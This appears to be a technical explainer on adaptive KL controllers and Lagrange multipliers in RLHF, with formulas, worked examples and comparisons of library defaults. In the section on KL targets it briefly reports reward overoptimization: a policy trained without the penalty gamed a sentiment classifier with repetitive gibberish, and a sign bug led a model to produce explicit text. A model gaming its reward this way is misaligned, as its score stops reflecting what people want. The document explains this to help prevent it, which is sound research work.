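# Adaptive KL controllers and Lagrange multipliers in RLHF for language models

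## Background: reward, divergence and constraints in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its responses score well on the second model. The training nearly always has more than one aim. The language model should score higher while staying close to the version it started from, and it should help users without writing harmful text. Each aim has a weight in the training objective.

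Adaptive KL controllers and Lagrange multipliers are two ways to adjust such a weight during training. An adaptive KL controller raises the penalty on drift from the starting model when measured drift exceeds a target, and lowers the penalty when drift is below the target. A Lagrange multiplier is the weight on a constraint, such as a ceiling on average harmfulness. It grows while the model violates the constraint and shrinks while the model satisfies it.

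RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is now one component of post-training, alongside supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard pipeline has three stages, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives a sense of their size. In the first stage the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the *reference policy*, written π_ref. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy π is the language model, and the action is a response y to a prompt x.)

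In the second stage labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. Every ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the researchers fitted a *reward model* r to these pairs by the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are each preferred with 50% probability. A response that leads by 1 is preferred with 73% probability, and one that leads by 3 with 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the labelers' choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other. The choices are noisy. For example, InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

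The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point is a convention. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original model. The choice of zero point is harmless when the only goal is more reward, but it matters when someone wants to impose a limit on the reward.

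The third stage is reinforcement learning, classically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO for robotics simulations and Atari games. In each iteration, the current policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A value function, which is a network that predicts the expected reward, provides a baseline. The *advantage* A estimates how much better or worse than that baseline a choice turned out. Several rounds of gradient steps then make choices with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

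Several rounds on one batch can push the policy much too far, so PPO clips. Let q be the probability of a choice under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min(q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), with ε typically 0.2

When A = 1, the objective rises as q goes from 1 to 1.2 and is flat beyond that, so the gradient there is zero. When A = −1, the objective is flat once q falls below 0.8. If q has instead risen to 1.5, the minimum selects the unclipped value of −1.5, and the full gradient still acts to lower q. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured a score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the update.

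Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy just before it. It does nothing about the sum of a thousand updates.

### The KL penalty

Total drift matters because a reward model is trustworthy only near the text it was fitted on. Further out, its score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimization*. The usual remedy is a charge for distance from the reference policy, in the form of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

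KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is not symmetric. In this direction, as Lambert notes, the penalty is large where the new model assigns substantial probability to text that is unlikely under the reference model.

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, but the sum is an average under π, so it can be estimated from the responses that training already samples from π. An implementation runs both models over each sampled response and, for every token (a word or piece of a word), subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's. Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the trained model gave probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 and the reference model 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.223, 0 and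 1.386, which sum to 1.609 nats. The total for a single response can be negative even though the true divergence cannot, so a sound estimate requires averaging over many responses.

Subtracting the estimate from the score gives the quantity that PPO actually maximises:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

β is the *KL coefficient*. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles. At that value, a three-token response with a score of 2 and the log-ratios above would receive a reward of 2 − 0.161 = 1.839. The InstructGPT researchers applied the penalty separately to each token.

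Besides keeping the reward model within its range, the KL penalty preserves variety and stops the language model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the penalty also partly defined the task, because labelers judged only the style of a passage and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance.

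### What a given β buys

For any fixed β the problem has an exact solution. Writing it down takes one rearrangement: mean reward minus β times the divergence from π_ref equals a constant minus β times the divergence from another distribution, π*. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π* itself:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference policy.

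| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.522 | 0.319 | 0.159 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.321 | 0.290 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.935 | 2.86 | 1.95 |

The policy barely moves at β = 5, but by β = 0.5 it gives almost no probability to A and B. The last step, from β = 1 to 0.5, adds 0.86 of reward and 1.18 nats of KL divergence, which is less reward per nat than any earlier step. The formula depends on r and β only through their ratio, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward model.

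Computing Z(x) for a real language model would require summing over every possible text, so training uses PPO instead of the formula. Training also stops short of the formula's optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two on a task with a known reward and found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations. Longer training closed most of it.

Rafailov and colleagues derive direct preference optimization (DPO) by solving the formula for r, which expresses the reward of a response in terms of the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the language model can learn directly from the comparisons with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or PPO.

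### Limits instead of weights

A single score cannot capture everything that people want from a response. The InstructGPT researchers faced this problem when users asked for harmful things. In training, they had labelers put helpfulness first, because putting truthfulness and harmlessness first would have required design decisions that they left to future work. In the final evaluations, they had labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

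One fix is to add a second score with its own weight. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) argues that no straightforward relation connects such a weight to the resulting behaviour, so tuning weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. It is often simpler to set an upper limit on the second quantity directly. Control theorists call a sequential decision problem with such limits a *constrained Markov decision process*. An agent moves through states, its actions bring rewards, and it must maximise the total of one reward while keeping the totals of the others within their limits. RLHF is the one-step case, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after that action.

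Let c(x, y) be the output of a cost model, a learned score of how harmful a response is, and let b be the *cost limit*. The constrained problem is

maximise E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ b

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the responses of π. The word "average" carries a good deal here. A limit on every single response would be the natural demand, but Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, consider that problem hard to solve with neural networks, and they follow many earlier researchers in relaxing it to the mean. The arbitrary zero point of learned scores also returns at this step. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, show that one can add any offset to the scores for a prompt without altering a single predicted comparison, though the average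 moves. A cost limit of 0 therefore means something only after someone has fixed what a cost of 0 is.

The method of Lagrange turns the limit back into a weight:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − λ·(E[c] − b), with λ ≥ 0

The policy may produce costly responses, but it loses λ units of reward for each unit of cost c, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. When λ is fixed, the problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λc in place of r, and the closed-form solution applies with the same substitution.

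In the three-response example, let A and B have a cost of −1 (harmless) and C a cost of +2 (harmful), with β = 1 and b = 0.

| λ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean reward | Mean cost | Best value of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 1.231 |
| 0.348 | 0.283 | 0.384 | 0.333 | 1.38 | 0.00 | 1.101 |
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.538 | 0.066 | 0.74 | −0.80 | 1.416 |

With a multiplier of 0, the policy exceeds the cost limit. With a multiplier of 1, it stays far below the limit but earns only about half the reward it earns at 0.348, where the mean cost is exactly 0. Even at 0.348, the policy gives the harmful response one time in three, because the harmless responses offset its cost in the average. Latham and Moharrami state explicitly that a guarantee of this type does not cover individual prompts, individual responses, or a change in the mix of prompts.

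Nobody knows the right price in advance, so algorithms search for it by alternating two steps. The *primal step* improves the policy at the current price. The *dual update* then changes the price according to the measured violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(E[c] − b))

where α is a step size. Start the example at λ = 0 with α = 0.2 and solve each primal step exactly. The mean cost of 0.76 raises λ to 0.152. The policy's best response to that price has a mean cost of 0.42, which raises λ to 0.236, and the next round takes it to 0.283. The increments shrink as the cost nears its limit, and λ settles at 0.348. There neither step changes anything: the policy maximises L at that price, and the price minimises L for that policy. Such a pair is a *saddle point*. With real language models the primal step is only approximate, and Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective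 Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, sort existing methods largely by how thoroughly they carry it out before the price moves again.

### Why the right price exists

It is not obvious that there is a value of λ that reproduces the limit. The easy half of the argument shows that, for any λ ≥ 0, the best value of L is at least as high as the best value of the constrained problem. This is because a policy that respects the limit has E[c] − b at or below zero, so the last term of L cannot lower its value. *Strong duality* means that the two best values are equal at the λ that minimizes the best value of L. In the example, the last column of the table is lowest at λ = 0.348, where it is 1.101. The constrained optimum has the same value, a mean reward of 1.384 minus a divergence of 0.283 nats.

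In constrained RLHF, strong duality follows from three properties of the problem: any mixture of two policies is also a policy, the KL term makes the objective concave (a dome with a single top), and the mean cost is linear in the probabilities. Latham and Moharrami also have to assume *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to have a mean cost strictly below the limit. In the example, always answering A meets this condition, with a cost of −1 against a limit of 0. For a chatbot, a model that declines harmful requests would normally meet it. If the limit is lower than any cost the model can reach, no value of λ is high enough to enforce it, and the dual update raises λ forever.

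Problems with many steps lack this concavity, but Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is still zero if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. They also showed that the gap stays small when the policy is a neural network, provided the network can approximate every policy closely. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a constrained problem is fundamentally no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from finding the multipliers. Training may still fail to find a good multiplier. The objective is not concave in the network's parameters, as Li and colleagues point out, so alternating updates to the policy and multiplier need extra assumptions or a different algorithm to guarantee convergence.

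β and λ play the same role in the objective, since each multiplies a quantity that the developers want to keep low. A researcher can fix either weight before training, or a rule can adjust it during training in response to measured divergence or cost.

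## How an adaptive KL controller works

Researchers were adjusting β during training before they applied RLHF to language models. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO includes a rule for doing so, as an alternative to clipping. The controller that OpenAI researchers built for language models two years later also adjusts β, but it measures drift from a different starting point and changes β in much smaller steps.

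### Doubling and halving in the PPO paper

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization, sets a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy. The theory behind it actually suggests a penalty. The trouble, as Schulman and colleagues explain, is that no single β works well across different problems, or even throughout one problem, because conditions change as the policy learns. In their adaptive variant, each iteration maximises the average of

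q·A − β·KL(π_old‖π)

where π_old is the policy that generated the current batch, q is the probability ratio and A is the advantage. After several rounds of gradient steps, the algorithm measures the divergence d and compares it with a target, d_targ:

- if d is above 1.5 × d_targ, β doubles;
- if d is below d_targ / 1.5, β halves;
- if d is anywhere in between, β stays the same.

The new β applies to the next iteration. With a target of 0.01 nats, the band runs from about 0.0067 to 0.015. An update that moves the policy by 0.04 nats doubles β from 1 to 2, and if the next update moves it by 0.02, β doubles again to 4. Schulman and colleagues chose the constants 1.5 and 2 heuristically and found that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them. The initial β hardly mattered either, since ten iterations can change it a thousandfold.

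The rule measures the new policy's divergence from the previous iteration's policy, so the divergence starts at zero in each iteration. Like clipping, the rule limits the size of each update but not the total drift from a reference policy.

It also did worse than clipping. Schulman and colleagues compared the options on their seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task:

| Restraint on the update | Settings | Average normalised scores |
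|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive β | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 nats | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed β | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by only 0.02. The table has no error bars, and each score averages 21 runs of a small network, so this is weak evidence that adaptation helped. The paper kept the adaptive penalty as a baseline, and clipping became the standard form of PPO.

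Clipping and the KL penalty are more closely related than the table suggests. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly if its coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient is a step function that jumps at the edge of the range that clipping permits. The two losses gave indistinguishable training curves on five robotics benchmarks. Clipping is therefore equivalent to a penalty that adapts for each sample, while the 2017 rule sets one coefficient for a whole iteration.

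### A target for total drift

Ziegler and colleagues adapted β because models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. Training stops short of the optimum for a given β, so two runs can end at different points on the way to it. If one model then scores higher than another, it may have learned better or simply drifted further from the reference policy.

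Their solution was to fix the divergence and let β vary. After each batch, the controller computes a relative error and rescales β:

e = clip((KL(π‖π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β·(1 + K·e), with K = 0.1

The paper calls this a "log-space proportional controller". A proportional controller corrects in proportion to the error. This one corrects the logarithm of β, because multiplying β by 1 + K·e adds roughly K·e to log β. As a result, β can never become negative.

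For one set of experiments Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats. At that divergence, a typical response is about 3,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model (e⁸ ≈ 2,981). The controller responds as follows:

| Measured divergence (nats) | Relative error | Error after clipping | Change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −2.0% |
| 7.2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1.0% |
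| 8.0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 8.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.5% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.20 | +2.0% |
| 24 | 2.00 | 0.20 | +2.0% |

When the KL is outside the range from 6.4 to 9.6 nats, β changes at its maximum rate of 2% per batch. This cap protects training from a single outlier measurement, but it means the controller reacts no faster to a KL of 24 nats than to one of 12.

At 2% per batch, β takes 35 updates to double (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2.0), while the PPO rule doubles it in one. But 35 updates is a small part of a training run. For the tasks where they used the controller, Ziegler and colleagues trained for about 1,950 updates (2 million sampled responses in batches of 1,024). A tenfold change in β takes 116 updates, or 6% of that run, so a badly chosen initial β wastes some training time but does little other harm.

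The three-response example from the background section shows how the controller settles. The target is 0.77 nats, the optimal policy's divergence at β = 1. The controller starts at β = 2, and we assume that the policy reaches its optimum for the current β before every update. The initial divergence is 0.16 nats, far below the target, so each update lowers β by 2%. After 29 updates, β is 1.11 and the divergence is within 20% of the target. The corrections then shrink, and β is about 1.01 after 40 updates.

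Each update multiplies the previous β, so β accumulates all past errors and stops changing only when the divergence equals the target. In this way, it resembles a Lagrange multiplier on a divergence limit. This adjustment also keeps the final divergence the same when the reward scale changes. If all the rewards double, the controller eventually doubles β too, and the policy returns to the same divergence.

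A real language model moves only part of the way to its optimum between updates of β. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, with a divergence of 0, so the controller always begins by lowering β, even if the initial value was right. If the model takes 100 batches to reach 6.4 nats, β falls to 13% of its initial value in that time. The model may then overshoot the target before β recovers, and this kind of delay can make a controller oscillate.

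PPO still clips updates relative to the previous policy while the controller adjusts the penalty for diverging from the reference policy, and the two policies are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a careful reproduction of OpenAI's code, describes the controller as measuring divergence from the "previous policy", but the formula uses the reference policy. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* also specifies the divergence between the newest policy and the initial one.

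### The version in public libraries

Public code expresses the same rule with different parameters. The version in OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* is typical. It takes an initial coefficient, a target and a *horizon*, and after each batch it receives the measured divergence and a step count, `n_steps`. The clipped error is the same as in the paper, and the update is

β ← β·(1 + e·n_steps/horizon)

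The gain K is now n_steps/horizon, where n_steps is the number of responses in the batch. Hugging Face reports that OpenAI used an initial coefficient of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000. With that horizon, a batch of 1,024 gives K = 0.1024, close to the 0.1 in the paper.

Expressing the gain this way makes the controller's speed depend on the number of responses rather than the number of updates. With a horizon of 10,000 and the error at its limit of 0.2, β doubles after about 35,000 responses, whether they arrive in 34 large batches or 270 small ones. A longer horizon makes β change more slowly.

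*PPO Trainer*, the documentation for version 0.11.0 of Hugging Face's TRL library, lists adaptive control as on by default, with an initial coefficient of 0.2, a target of 6 nats, a horizon of 10,000 and a batch size of 128. With these values, K is 0.0128, about an eighth of the paper's gain. The default run length is 20,000 steps, which the configuration code divides by the batch size to get 157 batches.

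| Configuration | Gain K | Largest change per update | Updates to double β | Updates in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, batches of 1,024 | 0.1 | 2% | 35 | about 1,950 |
| TRL 0.11.0 defaults, one process | 0.0128 | 0.256% | 271 | 157 |
| Horizon of 10,000, `n_steps` set to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002% | about 34,700 | depends on the user |

Under the TRL defaults, β would rise only from 0.2 to 0.30 over the run even if the divergence were above the target at every measurement, and it would fall only to 0.13 if the divergence were always below. The coefficient is therefore close to fixed, and its initial value matters a great deal. β can change more in a longer run. It can also change more in parallel training, because the Hugging Face trainer code multiplies the batch size by the number of processes. With eight processes, the global batch is 1,024 responses and the gain returns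 to 0.1024.

The last row of the table shows the result of an easy mistake. OpenDILab documents `n_steps` as the "number of training steps taken", so a programmer might count each batch as one step and pass 1. The controller could then change β by at most 4% over a run as long as Ziegler and colleagues'.

Parameter names can also be confusing. In TRL, `target` is the controller's target of 6 nats, while `target_kl`, which defaults to 1, belongs to a separate option that stops the optimisation loop early when divergence gets too high. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* (2025), the documentation for the verl training library, uses `target_kl` for the controller's own target. Verl users can choose between a fixed and an adaptive coefficient, but the KL penalty in the reward is off by default. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that TRL's developers later deleted their controller.

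A correctly configured controller can still fail to hold its target. When Hugging Face reproduced the OpenAI experiments with GPT-2 XL, a larger model than the one in OpenAI's released code, the divergence in one seed reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. The cause appeared to be PyTorch's version of the Adam optimiser, which makes larger updates early in training than the TensorFlow version OpenAI had used. After two rounds of gradient steps, the approximate divergence between successive policies was already six times as large with PyTorch's version. At 17.5 nats the relative error is 1.9, but the controller limits it to 0.2, so β rose by 2% in one update instead of 19%. The policy can move much faster than β, so the controller depends on some other mechanism to keep individual policy updates small.

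### What the target buys

Controlling the divergence helped Ziegler and colleagues test how much human data a reward model needs. They first replaced the human labelers with a sentiment classifier, so that the true reward was known, and trained a 124-million-parameter model to continue book passages in a positive tone. They ran five seeds per condition, all with the 8-nat target. Without a common target, differences in drift could have made the runs harder to compare. Reward models trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons led to almost as much true reward as training on the classifier directly.

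They then used human labelers and a model of 774 million parameters. The KL target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description, or roughly 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token over 24-token continuations. With only 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. The controller was an optional part of their method, and for the summarisation tasks in the same paper they went back to a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

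They also used the sentiment classifier to plot reward against KL divergence from the reference model. As the divergence increased, reward rose steadily and the text became less natural. They could compute the best possible reward only for small divergences, because doing so meant sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). The number of samples needed grows roughly as e^KL, from about 3,000 per prompt at 8 nats to hundreds of millions at 20. PPO continued to reach higher rewards at divergences too large for this method to be practical.

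That curve cannot show where to set the target. The classifier's score was the true objective by definition, so a higher score counted as better at any KL divergence, and people could notice the loss of naturalness only by reading the samples. People still have to choose the target divergence, and the controller then finds the β that produces it.

At the far end of the curve, where Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, the model produced gibberish, such as the word "easily" several times in a row, and gave nearly the same string for unrelated prompts. Its mean score was about +8.0, which means the classifier assigned a 99.97% probability to the text being positive.

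They also tried replacing the KL penalty with an *entropy bonus*, a common reinforcement learning device that rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. They aimed for an entropy of 30 nats. The output was more varied, still gibberish, and scored about +8.0 as well. The definition of KL divergence explains why the bonus was not enough:

−β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·(entropy of π) + β·E[log π_ref(y|x)]

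The first term on the right is the entropy bonus. The second keeps the output in recognisable English by rewarding text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

The KL penalty does not keep the content acceptable. During the project, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while training still pulled it toward natural language. The labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

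## When a KL controller is a Lagrange multiplier

An adaptive KL controller and a dual update both compare a measurement with a chosen value, then move a weight up or down. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the KL coefficient, β, "effectively acts as a Lagrange multiplier", and that the measured divergence minus the target is exactly the gradient for such a multiplier. This is correct about the value β settles at in ordinary cases, but only roughly correct about how β gets there, and it fails when the policy cannot reach the target.

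### From a KL limit to β

Suppose the developers choose a limit δ on total drift, in nats, instead of a weight:

maximise E[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ δ

The Lagrangian is

L(π, β) = E[r] − β·(KL(π‖π_ref) − δ), with β ≥ 0

This is the Lagrangian from the background section with divergence in place of cost. For a fixed β, the term βδ is constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises the ordinary objective, reward minus β times divergence. That policy is π*, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) solve the problem with a KL limit directly and find the same family of policies. They prove that the solution is unique and that its reweighting is just strong enough for the divergence to reach the limit. In their proof, the strength of the reweighting is 1 divided by the multiplier, so the multiplier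 on a KL limit is the same number as the KL coefficient.

To find that number, let g(β) be the best value of L at a given β. Substituting π* gives

g(β) = β·δ + β·E[log Z(x)]

where Z(x) is the partition function at that β. By strong duality, the right multiplier minimises g. The function is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Its slope is

g′(β) = δ − KL(π*‖π_ref)

Only the β written explicitly in L contributes to this slope. π* is already the best policy, so a tiny adjustment to it leaves L unchanged to first order. Gradient descent then gives the dual update:

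β ← max(0, β + α·(KL(π*‖π_ref) − δ))

In the three-response example with a limit of 0.77 nats, the slope is 0.61 at β = 2, zero at β = 1 and −1.18 at β = 0.5, so descent moves β toward 1 from either side.

Some algorithms minimise g directly instead of adjusting β slightly after each batch. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) does this for simulated robots, and *TROLL* (2025) solves for a multiplier at each token of a language model's response. Both limit divergence from a recent version of the policy, and the sums this requires are practical to compute. Computing Z(x) is impractical when the limit is on total drift from the reference policy, but a controller needs only the measured divergence.

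### An example with normally distributed rewards

An invented case shows how the target, β and the reward scale depend on one another. Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (This σ has nothing to do with the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula.) Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) and rescaling it produces another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by σ²/β. That shift is the gain in reward. The divergence between two such densities is the squared shift divided by 2σ², so

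KL = σ²/(2β²) and gain = σ²/β

Solving for β at a target of δ nats gives β = σ/√(2δ) and a gain of σ√(2δ).

| σ | KL target (nats) | β required | Gain in reward | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.5 | 40 | 4 |

Quadrupling the divergence doubles the gain. β is also the rate at which the gain increases with divergence. With σ = 1, raising the target from 8 to 9 nats increases the gain by 0.24, from 4 to 4.24, which is close to β = 0.25 per nat.

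The rows with σ = 10 describe the same reward model with every score multiplied by 10. The required β is ten times as large, but the target and the resulting policy are unchanged. Abdolmaleki and colleagues explain that they replaced a KL penalty with a KL limit because the relative scale of reward and divergence is arbitrary, which makes the penalty's weight hard to choose. *SPO* (2024), which presents another reinforcement learning algorithm, follows the same reasoning and reports that a single limit worked in all the environments tested.

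Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1, so σ = 1 is the natural value to use when comparing with their targets of 6 to 10 nats. This value is somewhat too high, because their variance also includes differences between prompts, and only the spread among responses to the same prompt matters here.

The spread also varies from prompt to prompt. At β = 0.25, the policy drifts by 2 nats on a prompt with σ = 0.5 and by 14 nats on a prompt with σ = 1.32. An equal mix of the two averages 8 nats, so a controller with that target leaves β unchanged. Yang and colleagues apply their limit to every prompt individually, which would require a separate β for each. The controller's single β is the multiplier for a looser constraint that limits only the average.

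### The controller's version of the dual update

The controller multiplies β by 1 + K·e, where e is the relative error. When the error is small enough to escape clipping, this is the same as

β ← β + (K·β/δ)·(KL − δ)

This is a dual update whose step size α equals K·β/δ. With K = 0.1, β = 0.25 and a target δ of 8 nats, the step size is about 0.003. The step shrinks with β, so β stays above zero without a cut-off.

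*Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020), a robotics paper, uses nearly the same rule. Its algorithm also limits divergence from a prior policy, and it scales the multiplier's gradient by the multiplier's current value so that the search converges regardless of the size of the learned values. If that scaling is a multiplication, the KL controller differs only in dividing the error by the target and clipping the result.

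These extra factors are all positive, so they change how fast β moves but not its resting point. The same is true of a change of variable. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) treats a related problem, planning for the worst environment within a KL limit, and works with the inverse of the multiplier. The slope then gains a factor of one over the squared variable, but it is still zero exactly where the divergence equals the limit.

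Percentage steps have a practical advantage when the reward scale is unknown. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) multiplied the rewards in a simulated navigation task by 10 without changing the costs. The best policy stayed the same, but the multiplier had to become ten times as large. Their update adds a fixed multiple of the violation, so scaling the rewards had the same effect as dividing all the controller's settings by 10. They fixed this by rescaling the gradients. The KL controller changes β by a percentage, so raising it from 0.025 to 0.25 takes as many updates as raising it from 2.5 to 25.

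Clipping the error can change the average KL at which the controller settles if the measurements are noisy and skewed. Suppose the target is 8 nats, nine batches out of ten measure 7.82, and the tenth measures 20. The nine small errors of −0.022 cancel the one clipped error of +0.2, so β stays about the same even though the average divergence is 9.04 nats. An unclipped dual update would keep raising β until the average fell to 8.

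The derivation also assumes that the policy is the best one for the current β, which real training does not achieve. A step in Yang and colleagues' proof shows that, for a policy at exactly the target divergence, the distance from the optimal policy equals the shortfall in reward divided by β. With σ = 1 and β = 0.25, a policy at 8 nats that gains 3.5 in reward instead of the optimal 4 is 2 nats away from the optimal policy. The controller makes no correction because it receives only the divergence, which is already on target.

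### Proportional in name, integral in effect

Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a proportional controller, and the *change* in log β is indeed proportional to the clipped error. But these changes accumulate, so the level of β follows integral control. A room heater shows the difference. Under proportional control, the heater's power depends on how cold the room is now, and it returns to its baseline when the room reaches the desired temperature. If that baseline is too low for a winter day, the room settles below the desired temperature, because the heater gives extra heat only while the room is too cold. Under integral control, the power rises a little for every minute that the room is too cold, and stays at its new level once the temperature is right.

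Writing out many updates of the KL controller shows that it works in the second way:

log β after t updates ≈ log β₀ + K·(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_t)

The ordinary Lagrange multiplier update also adds up past errors, so Stooke and colleagues classify it as integral control. They point out that the integral term eliminates lasting constraint violations.

In the normal example with σ = 1 and a target of 8 nats, an initial β of 0.5 lets the policy drift by only 2 nats. A purely proportional rule would set β to 0.5·(1 + 0.1·e) after each batch and, even without clipping, would settle at a divergence of 2.3 nats. The actual controller keeps lowering β while the divergence is below 8 nats, and β gets close to 0.25 in about 40 updates if the policy adapts quickly enough to each change.

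Integral control can cause oscillation. To damp it, Stooke and colleagues add a true proportional term and a derivative term to the multiplier. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* builds on their work.

### A target or a ceiling

Ziegler and colleagues vary β to achieve "a particular value" of the divergence. Moskovitz and colleagues describe the same target as effectively an upper limit. The first is an equality constraint and the second is an inequality. For an inequality, the multiplier is zero whenever the limit has no effect, and it never goes below zero. Li and colleagues describe this cut-off at zero as standard in constrained RLHF. For an equality, the multiplier can have either sign, and a negative one would reward the policy for increasing the divergence. Moskovitz and colleagues use both types of constraint in their own method, for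 limits on reward models. They squash inequality multipliers into the range from 0 to 1 and equality multipliers into the range from −1 to 1.

The controller's β can approach zero but is always positive, so it doesn't exactly match the multiplier for either kind of constraint. An inequality constraint's multiplier can be zero, and an equality constraint's can also be negative. This makes no difference in most RLHF runs, because more drift allows more reward. The best policy with a divergence of at most 8 nats therefore has a divergence of exactly 8, and an equality constraint gives the same β.

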